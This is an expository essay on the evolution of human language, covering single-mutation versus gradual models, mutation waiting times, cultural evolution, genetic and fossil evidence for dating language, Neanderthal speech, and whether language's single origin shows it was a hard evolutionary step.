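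de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, made the comparison. For the sake of argument, they granted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions: one mutation produced Merge, a single copy of it was enough, and it benefited its carrier however many others had it. It spread within about 100,000 years through a population equivalent to at most 15,000 breeding individuals. Their calculation separates the chance that a mutation with a given advantage arises from the chance that, once it has arisen, it spreads to everyone.

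If carriers have on average 1 + s times as many offspring as others, the chance that a single new copy spreads to everyone is approximately

1 − e^(−2s/(2+s)).

A mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 1% chance of spreading, while one that doubles the number of offspring has about a 49% chance.

However, mutations with large advantages are far less likely to arise. De Boer and colleagues used a result from extreme value theory that the advantages of new beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution when an organism is already well adapted. Measurements on viruses put the average advantage between 1/53 and 1/37, and they chose 1/30 to avoid underestimating how often large mutations arise. The chance that a beneficial mutation has an advantage of at least s is then e^(−30s), which is about 5% for an advantage of 10% and about one in ten trillion for an advantage of 100%.

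De Boer and colleagues then simulated a population of 1,500 and added up the advantages of the mutations that arose and spread, stopping when the total reached 100%. In almost every run, at least one mutation had an advantage between 10% and 40%. With these settings, the average mutation that spreads adds about 6.5%, so it takes around sixteen to reach 100%. Only about one in a trillion of the mutations that spread would be large enough to reach 100% alone. They conclude that the most likely history is a moderate number of mutations of moderate size, and that evolutionary theory gives no independent support to the single-mutation hypothesis.

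The result is convincing evidence against a mutation that immediately doubled its carriers' offspring, but it depends heavily on assuming an advantage that large. If Merge at first gave an advantage of only 10%, nearly one successful mutation in five would be large enough, and a saltational account doesn't need Merge to have provided its full advantage immediately. The distribution also comes from viruses and covers only the size of advantages, so it can't show whether any mutation could produce Merge.

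Gradualists must also explain how the first mutations for language spread. If a mutation helps only when other people share it, its first carriers gain almost nothing, and de Boer and colleagues found that such mutations are much less likely to spread. The problem is less severe if listeners without the mutation can guess much of the meaning from context, or if the carriers mostly talk to relatives who also inherited it.

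### Structure that speakers built up themselves

Genes may have contributed less to language than either side of this dispute supposes. If speakers built up much of the structure of language by learning it, using it and passing it on, biological evolution needed only to produce people who could do those things. The linguist Simon Kirby has argued that languages become more regular because only patterns that children can learn from limited examples survive. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater proposed that languages adapted to human brains much more than brains adapted to languages, since linguistic conventions change too quickly for genes to keep up. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and suggests that even some of the mental mechanisms for processing language are inherited culturally.

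Deaf children without access to a sign language offer the clearest evidence of how much language people can create without one to learn from. *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) reports that these children invent gestures for objects and actions, called homesign, and combine them in a consistent order. Children in the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua all tend to put the object before the action, as in "grape eat". They do not develop a stable vocabulary alone. In Nicaragua, one appeared only after schools brought homesigners together in the mid-1980s, and other features appeared only with later groups of children, who could learn from the first signers.

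One of these changes was that signers began to describe the parts of an event separately. To describe a ball bouncing down a hill, the first Nicaraguan signers usually showed the bouncing and the downward path in a single movement. Later groups tended to use a separate sign for each, which let them reuse either sign in other sentences. Laboratory experiments in which each person learns from the previous one have produced a similar shift.

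All these signers had modern human brains, so the Nicaraguan case can't show what earlier species could do. The consistent order in homesign may well reflect an inherited tendency. But grammar can clearly grow a good deal within a few groups of learners without any genetic change. So people who used a simple language at some point in the past did not necessarily have a simpler capacity for language than ours.

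Culture can also make a slight inherited tendency look like a strict one. Suppose there are two types of grammar, and learners almost perfectly copy whichever one they hear. In each generation, 2% of communities with type B switch to type A, while 0.1% of communities with type A switch to type B. After 100 generations, about 84% of communities that started with B have A, and eventually about 95% do. An observer might conclude that genes make type A nearly compulsory, even though each learner has only a weak preference for it. Arnon and colleagues describe models in which cultural transmission has this effect and natural selection then does little to favor genes for strong preferences. A universal feature of languages is therefore poor evidence for a large genetic step.

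Recent accounts mostly combine biology and culture. Arnon and colleagues treat language as a combination of several abilities with separate histories, including learning to produce new sounds, organizing signals into systems, and wanting to share information. They consider theories that attribute language to one genetic mutation untenable given modern biology. A change in one letter of FOXP2, a gene related to speech, can seriously impair a child's speech, but no single change is enough to produce a brain that learns to speak.

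*The body in language, the language beyond the body* (2026) likewise proposes that biological and cultural evolution first produced a brain ready for language, and cultural evolution then developed grammar and storytelling. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* (2025) links the growing complexity of languages to a social cause, people becoming more cooperative.

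Such accounts list the components of language but don't yet explain how it evolved. In *Cross-modular integration and the missing mechanism in biocultural accounts of language*, Shi, Jiang and Pei (2026) object that Arnon and colleagues do not say how sound learning, grammar and social understanding came to work as one system. They suggest that the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for remembering events, helps to connect these abilities. Patients with damage to it have trouble adapting what they say to what a listener knows. That supports a role for the hippocampus in using language today, but it doesn't show how the connections evolved or how likely they were to evolve.

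### How long the mutations would take

A rough calculation shows when a genetic change becomes improbable. A population of 10,000 breeding individuals, in line with the estimates that de Boer and colleagues use, has 20,000 copies of the genome, two per individual. If each site in each copy has a 1 in 100 million chance of mutating per generation, a mutation at a particular site will appear somewhere in the population about once in 5,000 generations, or 140,000 years at 28 years per generation.

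Most new mutations soon disappear, even useful ones, because their few carriers may happen not to pass them on. By the standard approximation, a mutation with a small advantage has a chance of spreading equal to twice that advantage, which is 2% for an advantage of 1%. The mutation must therefore arise about 50 times, on average, before a copy spreads. At one occurrence every 140,000 years, the expected wait is 7 million years. The successful copy then takes only around 55,000 years to spread.

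A neutral mutation, which neither helps nor harms, spreads through a population only by luck. Its chance of doing so is one in 20,000, because the population has 20,000 copies of the gene. If the mutation arises once every 140,000 years, the expected wait for one that spreads is 20,000 × 140,000 years, or 2.8 billion years. This wait doesn't depend on population size, because a larger population produces more mutations but each has a smaller chance of spreading.

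Both figures assume that only one site will do. If many different mutations would have the same effect, the wait falls in proportion.

| Different mutations that would serve | Wait for a mutation with a 1% advantage | Wait for a neutral mutation that must spread first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 million years | 2.8 billion years |
| 10 | 700,000 years | 280 million years |
| 100 | 70,000 years | 28 million years |
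| 1,000 | 7,000 years | 2.8 million years |

A thousand sites would be only about one in every three million in the human genome, so the bottom row is not far-fetched. Nobody knows which row applies to language.

The single-site figures could easily be off several-fold. Under de Boer and colleagues' formula, a mutation with a 1% advantage has only half the standard chance of spreading, which doubles the wait from 7 million years to 14 million. A site can change into any of three other letters, and if only one of them helps, the wait triples to about 42 million years. A larger advantage shortens the wait, to less than a million years for a 10% advantage under the standard method. The neutral figure halves to 1.4 billion years if two mutations are useful only together and either can come first. The second mutation can also appear in a carrier before the first has reached everyone, but in a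 population this small that shortens the wait by less than a tenth.

Combinations of more mutations would take much longer. Two specific neutral mutations that had to spread in order would take 5.6 billion years, more than the 5.2 billion for which the Earth is likely to be habitable. Selection doesn't preserve neutral mutations, so the population may lose the first before the next one arises, and each additional mutation required multiplies the wait.

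The calculation also covers only one population. If fifty species had been equally ready for the change, the expected wait until it occurred in one of them would be one-fiftieth as long. If readiness was rare, the hard step may have been whatever produced it.

### Which accounts make language a hard step

The single mutation that Berwick and Chomsky propose would not have been a hard step if a brain one mutation away from Merge already existed. Even the pessimistic estimate of the expected wait, 42 million years, is less than 1% of the Earth's habitable period. The chance of success in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would be about 13% on that estimate and about 58% on the 7-million-year estimate. Language could therefore easily have failed to appear in our lineage, but over hundreds of millions of years it would probably have appeared somewhere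 on the planet.

A theory that language arose suddenly makes it a hard step if language depended on several specific mutations that were useless on their own, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggested. They added this requirement to the theory of Berwick and Chomsky, who propose a single mutation that immediately improved its carrier's thinking. So agreeing with Chomsky about Merge gives no reason to think that language was a hard step.

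The capacity for language may also have arisen suddenly, as a by-product of changes that spread for other reasons, which is roughly Tattersall's view. In that case, language was not a hard step if any large-brained social animal was likely to undergo those changes, but it may have been one if they were a rare accident of human anatomy.

Language is not a hard step either if it evolved gradually and every stage was useful. Sixteen improvements would take about 112 million years if they had to happen one after another, each gave a 1% advantage, and each required a mutation at one particular site. If a hundred different mutations could provide each improvement, the total would be about 1.1 million years. Mutations that are useful independently can also spread at the same time, which shortens the wait further. Gradual evolution becomes hard only if some stage was useless or harmful, because the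 population then has to get through that stage by luck. Such a stage is most likely at the beginning, when a speaker needs listeners who are willing and able to work out what the speaker means.

Cultural accounts require less genetic change, which makes the genetic part easier, because communities can develop vocabulary and much of grammar in a few generations once their members can copy signals and want to. The hard part could have been the origin of that ability and motivation. Arnon and colleagues report that many animals have some of the abilities behind language, but that a strong drive to share information is rare outside humans.

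The abilities that make up language can each be common even if the combination is rare. If language needed five abilities, each found in one species in a hundred and each independent of the others, only one species in ten billion would have all five. The abilities are unlikely to be independent, because an animal that already learns new sounds from its companions has more to gain from understanding what its companions mean. On the biocultural accounts, how improbable language was depends mostly on how strongly each ability favoured the next, which nobody has measured.

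## When did language emerge?

Speech leaves no fossils, and the oldest writing is only a little over 5,000 years old. Researchers therefore date indirect evidence, such as a division between populations, a change in a gene, a throat bone or an engraved stone, and infer the age of language from it. Their estimates range from about 50,000 years ago to half a million or more. They disagree mostly about how closely each kind of evidence is tied to language.

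### Population splits

Every human population has the full language capacity, so it was probably complete before the first populations divided. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to date the capacity in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*. The earliest known division separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from the ancestors of everyone else. Geneticists date the division, roughly speaking, by counting the differences between the two groups' DNA and dividing by the rate at which mutations build up.

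Miyagawa and colleagues gathered 15 such estimates, published between 2007 and 2023, and took the median for each type of DNA. The medians were about 135,000 years for whole genomes, 138,000 for Y chromosomes, which fathers pass to their sons, and 110,000 for mitochondrial DNA, which only mothers pass on. They settled on 135,000 years, give or take 20,000.

The individual estimates vary more than that margin suggests. Their ranges extend from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. Six of the 15 ranges do not include 135,000 years, with four entirely younger and two entirely older than 175,000 years. If the older dates are right, the capacity for language must be older too.

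The capacity must have existed by the time of the split, whatever its date, but it could be older. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* (Bellmann, Witt and Hoeschele, 2026) applies the same reasoning to music, which is also found in every known population. The oldest bone flutes are about 40,000 years old, but the argument implies that people were capable of music at least 95,000 years earlier. Bellmann and colleagues think some components, such as producing a rhythm, may go back six to eight million years, to our common ancestor with chimpanzees. The same reasoning would show that humans walked upright by 135,000 years ago, which is true, but their ancestors had already been doing so for millions of years.

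The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the two populations stayed apart after they divided. If people sometimes moved between them, a useful mutation that arose later in one could have spread through the other. Even if each copy had only a 2% chance of spreading, a few dozen migrants who carried it would probably have been enough. If language needed many mutations, each would have had to cross between the populations. The date is therefore least secure on a saltational account, where there may be only one mutation to pass on.

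Miyagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their date cannot show whether language arose suddenly or gradually. They consider it "highly implausible" that the capacity for language emerged after 135,000 years ago, as Chomsky and others had proposed. That conclusion is reasonable if there was little migration, but it does not establish how much earlier than that the capacity arose.

### FOXP2

Genes could in principle give both an earliest and a latest date for language. If scientists knew which mutations made language possible, they could look for them in the DNA of extinct humans and estimate when they spread. For several years, the gene FOXP2 seemed to carry such mutations. It became famous through a family in which half the members had a damaged copy that impaired their speech and grammar.

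Enard and colleagues (2002), in *Molecular evolution of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech and language*, compared the human gene with the versions in other apes, a monkey and a mouse. The gene codes for a protein of 715 amino acids. Apart from two repetitive stretches, the human and mouse proteins differ at only three positions. Two of the three changes happened in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage.

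Enard and colleagues then read about 14,000 letters of FOXP2 in 20 people from around the world, looking for traces of a selective sweep. When a useful mutation spreads quickly through a population, the DNA next to it spreads too and replaces the older variants. Most of the variation that remains is new and rare. FOXP2 had a large excess of rare variants, and only one of 313 other human genes had a larger one. Enard and colleagues estimated that the favoured version had reached everyone within the last 200,000 years, roughly since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

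Five years later, Krause, Lalueza-Fox and colleagues (2007) reported in *The Derived FOXP2 Variant of Modern Humans Was Shared with Neandertals* that Neanderthals had the same two changes. Benítez-Burraco, Longa and colleagues (2008) note in *Also sprach Neanderthalis… Or Did She?* that the DNA came from just two individuals, found at El Sidrón in Spain. One of the scientists involved cautioned in Scientific American's *Cave Speak* that many other, still unknown genes contribute to language. Even so, the discovery was hard to reconcile with a recent sweep, because the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated at least 500,000 years ago, on most estimates. A mutation that both groups inherited should not have first spread within the last 200,000 years.

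Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, resolved the conflict by repeating the 2002 analysis with more and better data. They used the same statistic, which is more negative when there are more rare variants. In 53 genomes from around the world, its value for FOXP2 was −1.31, among the lowest 5% of comparable stretches of the genome. But it was −0.57 for the Africans alone and about −0.66 for everyone else, and neither figure was unusual. The original signal seems to have come from mixing a minority of Africans with a majority of people from elsewhere. African populations have more genetic variety, so a few African genomes add many variants that look rare in the combined sample.

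Atkinson and colleagues also weakened a fallback theory that selection had favoured a different FOXP2 variant, one that Neanderthals lacked. They found the older version of the gene, without that variant, in 43% of copies among the ǂKhomani San of South Africa and 17% among the San of Namibia. Both groups have full human languages, so the variant can't be necessary for language.

The exact version of FOXP2 also seems to matter little among ordinary speakers. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* (Mueller, Murray and colleagues, 2016) tested 13 common variants in 812 people and found no link with language ability. A person needs two working copies of the gene to speak normally, but the same is true of many genes that are far older than language. The two human changes to the gene could have helped speech at any time before the split from Neanderthals,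 or may not have helped at all. A test by Atkinson and colleagues for selection more than 200,000 years ago was inconclusive.

### Other genetic evidence

NOVA1 is a more promising candidate for a change that Neanderthals lacked. It helps brain cells process the RNA copies of many other genes. The human protein differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) found the human version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. Three Neanderthals and a Denisovan, a member of another extinct human group, had the older version, which most mammals share.

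Tajima and colleagues edited mice to carry the human version. The mice grew normally, but their brains processed the RNA of several hundred genes differently. These included four of the 22 genes already linked to vocal behaviour, when chance would predict fewer than one. When separated from their mothers, 41 edited pups called about as often as 40 ordinary pups. They made fewer calls that jump in pitch, and more of those jumps reached high frequencies. Edited adult males used more variable high-pitched calls when courting.

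This is evidence that the mutation affects vocal control, but much weaker evidence that it affects language. Mouse calls are largely innate, and mother mice did not prefer the calls of either group of pups. Tajima and colleagues estimate that the mutation gave its human carriers a selective advantage of about 0.08%. That is enough for selection to favour it over many generations, but far less than one would expect from a mutation that gave people language by itself. The best test would be to check how well people without the mutation speak, but the six sequences without it are from anonymous donors.

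NOVA1 also gives only a broad range of dates. The mutation must have appeared after the split from Neanderthals and spread before human populations divided, which Tajima and colleagues place at roughly 200,000 years ago.

*The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* found traces of recent selection in other genes linked to language impairment and dyslexia. All the sweeps came after our ancestors separated from archaic humans such as Neanderthals. This doesn't show that language emerged recently, because later mutations erase the traces of older sweeps, and most methods of this kind can't detect sweeps much older than about 200,000 years.

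*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (Casten, Koomar et al., 2026) presents the main genetic evidence for an earlier date. Geneticists can add up the tiny effects of thousands of variants into a score that weakly predicts how well someone does on cognitive tests. Casten and colleagues divided such a score by when each part of the genome had changed. They focused on regions that changed unusually fast after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees and before they separated from those of Neanderthals, about 600,000 years ago. These regions make up less than 0.1% of the genome, and most do not code for proteins.

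They first studied 350 children who had taken 17 tests of language and thinking between kindergarten and fourth grade. About 300,000 variants from the rest of the genome explained 3.7% of the differences in how well the children repeated sentences, which is a good measure of general language ability. Adding 1,763 variants from the fast-changing regions raised this to 7.7%. The added variants had no detectable link with nonverbal intelligence.

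The results in larger groups were weaker:

| Group | People | Ability | Coefficient | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren in the first study | 350 | Repeating sentences | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| Participants in an autism study | 29,266 | Talking in short phrases or sentences | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Children in a study of development | 5,625 | Recalling spoken words | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Volunteers in the UK Biobank | 84,433 | Repeating sequences of numbers | 0.01 | 0.002 |

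The coefficients can't be compared directly because they are on different scales, and the UK Biobank analysis used a score based on reading. Casten and colleagues attribute the modest effects to briefer and more varied tests. Another likely reason is that small first studies tend to overestimate effects, since researchers follow up the results that look strongest. These regions probably explain a much smaller share of the differences than the four percentage points found in the 350 children.

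A separate test supports the link. Some people carry rare variants that restore the DNA sequence our ancestors had before they split from chimpanzees. In more than 2,000 genomes from the autism study, people with more of these variants in the fast-changing regions were more likely to have a language disorder, but not more likely to have an intellectual disability.

Casten and colleagues also calculated scores for eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans. These archaic humans averaged 0.91 standard deviations above the mean on the language-related part of the score and 3.02 below it on the rest. Neither figure reliably shows what Neanderthals could do, because such scores come from differences among living people, mostly Europeans, and often work poorly even in other living populations. Casten and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

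*Ancient regulatory evolution* is therefore decent evidence that some of the DNA that affects spoken language had changed by 600,000 years ago, but much weaker evidence that anyone was talking then. The same regions affect brain growth before birth, and similar sequences are more common in mammals that learn their calls than in those that don't. The early changes may have been useful for vocal learning or larger brains long before there were sentences.

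*The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* (Libedinsky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) dated individual variants and used them to estimate the age of each gene. The youngest tenth of genes, with estimated ages of about 54,000 to 7,000 years, are unusually active in part of Broca's area, a region at the front of the brain that is important for speech. This seems at first to suggest that language emerged recently, but genes that seem to support vocal learning in both humans and songbirds are older than average.

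A capacity that all populations share can't have originated as recently as 54,000 years ago, unless it spread between them afterwards. Libedinsky and colleagues, like Casten and colleagues in their main analysis, studied variants that differ between living people. A mutation that everyone carries can't explain why one child repeats sentences better than another, so such studies would miss a mutation that made language possible and then spread to everyone.

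### Throats and ears

Bones are more direct evidence about the speech of extinct humans. The hyoid is a small U-shaped bone that anchors the tongue. Few survive as fossils, but a Neanderthal skeleton about 60,000 years old, from Kebara Cave in Israel, has one that looks almost exactly like a modern human's. In 2013, Ruggero D'Anastasio and colleagues scanned it and modelled how it responded to force. Its internal structure was also much like ours, which suggests Neanderthals used it in similar ways.

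This doesn't show that Neanderthals talked. A hyoid gives limited information about the shape of the rest of the throat, and researchers have argued for decades about whether Neanderthals could make the full range of human vowels. The answer may not matter much, because a throat that can produce speech is no evidence of a brain that can control it for speech, and people who use sign languages don't need the throat at all. In 2016, Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues used X-ray video of a macaque to study its throat and concluded that it could make a range of distinct vowels. Macaques don't talk because their brains can't control their throats in the necessary way.

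Hearing may be a better guide, because there is less reason to have ears suited to speech if nobody speaks. In 2021, Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues used scans of Neanderthal skulls to reconstruct the ear and calculate how well it transmitted different frequencies. The range of frequencies that Neanderthals heard best was about as wide as ours, and wider than that of people who lived at Atapuerca in Spain about 430,000 years ago and were probably close relatives of the Neanderthals' ancestors. The researchers argued that the wider range helped Neanderthals communicate with a larger set of sounds, especially consonants.

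The calculation covers only the outer and middle ear, so it shows which sounds reached the inner ear but not how the brain processed them. A wider range would also help with calls that had no grammar. If the range widened as an adaptation to communication, that is good evidence that Neanderthals used their voices a lot, but poor evidence about what they could say.

### Ochre, beads and engravings

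Archaeologists look for objects that seem to stand for something. Words are symbols, so people who made other symbols may have had words too. About 100,000 years ago, people processed ochre, a reddish mineral pigment, in a workshop at Blombos Cave in South Africa. The cave also contained shell beads and pieces of ochre engraved with regular patterns about 77,000 years ago. At two other South African sites, people engraved geometric patterns on ostrich eggshells.

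Miyagawa and colleagues argue that such behaviour became routine only after about 100,000 years ago, and only in *Homo sapiens*. They propose that language triggered it. Other archaeologists think that people developed these habits piece by piece over a much longer period. Miyagawa and colleagues try to combine the two views by suggesting that language sped up changes already under way.

Such objects may not require language. People also mixed ochre into glue, and a necklace can be attractive without meaning anything. A half-million-year-old shell from Java has a zigzag probably engraved by an earlier species, *Homo erectus*. If engraved patterns were proof of language, this one would probably show that *Homo erectus* had language too, unless there is a reason to exclude it.

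The absence of symbols is even weaker evidence. If Miyagawa and colleagues are right about both dates, people were capable of language for about 35,000 years before they used symbols routinely. So we can't conclude from a lack of routine symbols that Neanderthals had no language.

Neanderthals sometimes buried their dead and decorated their bodies. Some researchers claim they also painted caves. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts over red paint in three Spanish caves to at least 64,000 years ago. That is about 20,000 years before the usual date for the arrival of modern humans in the region, so the team concluded that Neanderthals were the painters. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of a crust, which makes it seem older than it is, and questioned whether some of the crusts covered the paint. The dispute is unresolved. Even if the dates are right, most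 of the paintings are simple marks such as lines, dots and hand stencils.

### The case that Neanderthals had language

Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson argue that modern humans and Neanderthals both inherited something close to modern language from their common ancestor, who lived roughly half a million years ago. They reason that when two related species share a trait, the simplest explanation is that their ancestor had it. Neanderthals had the human changes to FOXP2, a hyoid similar to ours, large brains and sophisticated stone tools. They also had children with modern humans, and those children's descendants are alive today.

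This date doesn't conflict with the 135,000-year figure, which is only the latest possible date. Dediu and Levinson treat the shared traits as signs of language, while Berwick, Chomsky and Tattersall treat them as precursors to it. On the second view, Neanderthals could have had a throat and ears suited to speech and a large vocabulary of sounds without having Merge.

The arguments for and against Neanderthal language both have weaknesses. Dediu and Levinson rely on traits that language uses but that are not specific to it. Interbreeding shows that mixed children could live and have families among modern humans, but one modern parent's genes may have been enough for them to learn language. The case against Neanderthal language depends mainly on the scarcity of symbolic objects, which is poor evidence for the reason given above. No known genetic change in our lineage supports this case either.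 The best candidate is NOVA1, whose known effects are on the calls of mice.

The evidence that much of the equipment for speech is more than 500,000 years old is fairly strong, because it comes from largely independent genes and bones. It is reasonable to think that Neanderthals communicated with learned sounds, and probably with words. There is almost no evidence about whether they combined words into nested sentences.

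### What depends on the date

The date language emerged makes no difference to whether it was a hard step. Moving the date from 100,000 to one million years ago would shorten the 1.2-billion-year wait in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model by less than 0.1%. Either date falls well within the six million years in which the timing model allows at most one hard step.

The date matters more to the dispute over whether language evolved gradually or suddenly. If Neanderthals had none of the language capacity and modern humans had all of it by 135,000 years ago, it must have evolved within about 465,000 years, assuming the two lineages separated 600,000 years ago. That is less than half the 1.1 million years that sixteen small improvements might take one after another. A gradualist would then have to assume that several improvements spread at once, that the mutations arose more readily, or that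 fewer were needed. If Neanderthals had most of the capacity, gradual evolution had more than five million years to produce it.

An early date would not rule out a sudden origin, since a single mutation could have occurred in the common ancestor. But it would contradict the version Berwick and Chomsky defend, in which only our species had Merge. A late date would not prove a sudden origin either, because the final stage of a long process can be recent.

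If Neanderthals did speak, they may have inherited language from the ancestor they shared with us, or they may have evolved it separately, in which case language had two origins. Inheritance is more likely, because the changes to FOXP2 and the fast-changing regions are older than the split between their lineage and ours.

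## Does evolving only once show that language was improbable?

If Neanderthals inherited whatever language they had, then language has originated only once, as far as anyone knows. Biologists often judge how likely a trait was to evolve by how many times it originated. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 separate times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them was "not at all improbable". He also argued that intelligence must be very improbable, because only one of the about 50 billion species that have lived on Earth became intelligent.

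Mayr's argument does not account for the observation selection effect. Any species that asks how often language has evolved must already have it. Unless another species acquired language at nearly the same time, the first to ask will count one origin, whether language was likely or unlikely to evolve.

The 50 billion species were also not 50 billion independent attempts. Most had little or no brain, and close relatives share nearly all their genes. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who debated Mayr, added that many different routes could lead to intelligence, so the total chance might be high even if each route was very unlikely.

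### How much one origin can show

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the selection effect doesn't guarantee a second origin of language. Finding one would therefore be evidence about how readily it evolves.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explain how to use such evidence. In their constant-rate model, if language arises with an average wait of β years once some animals have everything it requires, the chance of at least one further origin within τ years is

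1 − e^(−τ/β).

When β is much longer than τ, this is roughly τ/β, so it shrinks towards zero as the average wait grows. The chance of a second origin within 300,000 years is about 3% if the average wait is 10 million years, and about 0.003% if it is 10 billion. Finding a second origin would therefore favour the shorter wait by about a thousand to one.

Not finding a second origin is much weaker evidence. If language is 300,000 years old and the average wait is 10 million years, the chance of seeing no second origin so far is e^(−0.03), or about 97%. If language is 600,000 years old, the chance is still 94%. So we can infer very little from the lack of another talking species, except that language probably doesn't arise every hundred thousand years or so.

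The long time before language evolved is more informative. Animals with fairly complex brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years, and if language evolved easily in them, one of them should have had it long ago. The table gives rough numbers. Its last column compares how well each average wait predicts a first origin now, after correcting for the selection effect, with an endless wait scoring 1. This assumes that some animals have had what language requires for the past 100 million years, and that such animals would last another billion years.

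| Average wait | Chance of no second origin in 300,000 years | How well it predicts a first origin after 100 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 5% | practically 0 |
| 1 million years | 74% | practically 0 |
| 10 million years | 97% | 0.005 |
| 100 million years | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion years | 99.97% | 1.5 |
| Endless | 100% | 1 |

On these assumptions, the silence is strong evidence against a wait of 10 million years or less. It barely distinguishes a wait of 100 million years, which would make language an easy step, from a wait so long that language evolves on almost no planet.

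The result depends on when animals first had what language requires. If only the hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) of the last two million years did, language arrived soon after it became possible. If such hominins would have lasted a billion years without language, an expected wait of 10 million years predicts the date about 80 times better than an endless wait. If they would have lasted only another 10 million years, it predicts the date only 1.4 times better. But if language required hominins like these, their origin could have been the hard step.

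### Why a trait can look unique

Some traits with one known origin may have evolved more than once. In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, Vermeij (2006) compared 55 innovations that had evolved repeatedly with 23 that biologists had traditionally considered unique, including the genetic code, feathers and human language. Most of the 23 were more than half a billion years old, while many of the 55 were much younger.

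Vermeij thought it unlikely that evolution had become more repetitive, and suggested instead that the evidence of other origins had disappeared. Mills and colleagues describe how he tested this idea with innovations that had evolved repeatedly and fairly recently, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Between 50% and 75% of the groups that evolved one of these innovations and left fossils contain five or fewer species. Small groups die out easily, and after a billion years nobody would know they had existed.

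The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how a trait that evolved more than once could appear to have evolved only once. Its ancestors took in photosynthesizing bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, much as the ancestors of plants had done more than a billion years ago. Some biologists count this as a second origin of the structures that plants use to capture light. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the photosynthetic *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably think these structures had evolved only once.

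Lost evidence explains language's apparent uniqueness poorly, because language is recent while most of Vermeij's unique traits are ancient, so there has been far less time for the evidence to disappear. However, conversations don't fossilize the way a snail's tooth does, so a species could have talked and gone extinct without leaving any sign of it. This is hard to rule out, but there is no evidence that it happened.

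Barrow and Tipler's requirement that a hard step should depend on many genes can help identify living animals whose ancestors had a trait and lost it, but not extinct groups that had the trait, because they left no living descendants to examine.

According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, Vermeij nevertheless thought language was one of the innovations so useful that they would evolve again if the history of life started over. The usefulness of language explains why it would spread once someone had it, but doesn't show that evolution would easily reach it. Vermeij's comparison of ancient and recent traits is also little evidence about language in particular.

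A second explanation for uniqueness is that the first species to evolve a trait prevents others from evolving it. Such a trait could be easy to evolve and still have only one origin. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* makes this argument about bacteria that get energy from light. They evolved this ability at least twice, using two unrelated sets of molecules. One uses the available light more efficiently and the other uses protein more efficiently, so neither could replace the other. Together they prevented a third kind from evolving, however easily it might otherwise have done so.

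Humans could have had a similar effect. Shulman and Bostrom write that humans have caused mass extinctions, including the loss of every other hominin, and now dominate the way of life that depends on tools. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among hominins or other primates, and that humans then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

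If the first talking species always prevents a second, the absence of a second is not evidence about how hard language is to evolve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' formula does not cover this case, because it assumes that the rate stays the same after the first origin. But talking humans probably would not prevent whales from evolving language, since whales don't compete with people for the same way of life. Competition could explain why no other ape talks today. It isn't needed to explain why whales don't talk if the average wait for a new origin is several million years or more, because humans have not been talking long enough for us to expect a second origin.

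Finally, a trait can be unique because people have described it narrowly. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Steven Pinker compared language to the elephant's trunk, which no other living animal has, to argue that a unique trait can evolve by ordinary natural selection. He imagined biologists who were elephants puzzling over how the trunk could have evolved, with some insisting that their closest living relatives, the small, trunkless hyraxes, must have one too. The elephant's extinct relatives support his argument, since mammoths and mastodons also had trunks.

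The elephant's trunk is unique if we describe it as "a long, boneless nose that can pick up a peanut", but octopuses and some monkeys also have "a flexible part of the body that grips things". Almost every species has some feature that is unique when described in enough detail, so uniqueness alone doesn't show that a feature was unlikely to evolve.

The comparison with elephants' trunks better supports the claim that natural selection could produce language than the claim that language was likely to evolve. The existence of trunks, like that of bats' sonar, is slight evidence that they are not extremely hard to evolve. The existence of language may provide no such evidence because of the selection effect, since we could not ask the question if language had not evolved.

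### What would count as a second origin

A second origin requires two species to have language and their last common ancestor to have lacked it. If Neanderthals inherited language from the ancestor they shared with modern humans, theirs would not count. Nicaraguan Sign Language doesn't count because modern humans created it, and neither do apes taught to use symbols, because the symbols came from a species that already had language.

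A second origin of language would also be more informative in some animals than in others. If Neanderthals had evolved language separately, it would show that the last stage was easy for our shared hominin ancestors, but not how rare those hominins were. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* argues that distantly related species are less likely to evolve the same adaptation, because they start from different ancestors. Language in whales would therefore be much stronger evidence that language evolves easily than language in a second hominin would be.

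Even a distant relative shares some ancestors with us. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes, which evolved separately in many animals but always rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins and on some of the same regulatory genes. A common ancestor already had both. If that ancestor had been very lucky to acquire those genes, we could not tell from the many times eyes evolved later.

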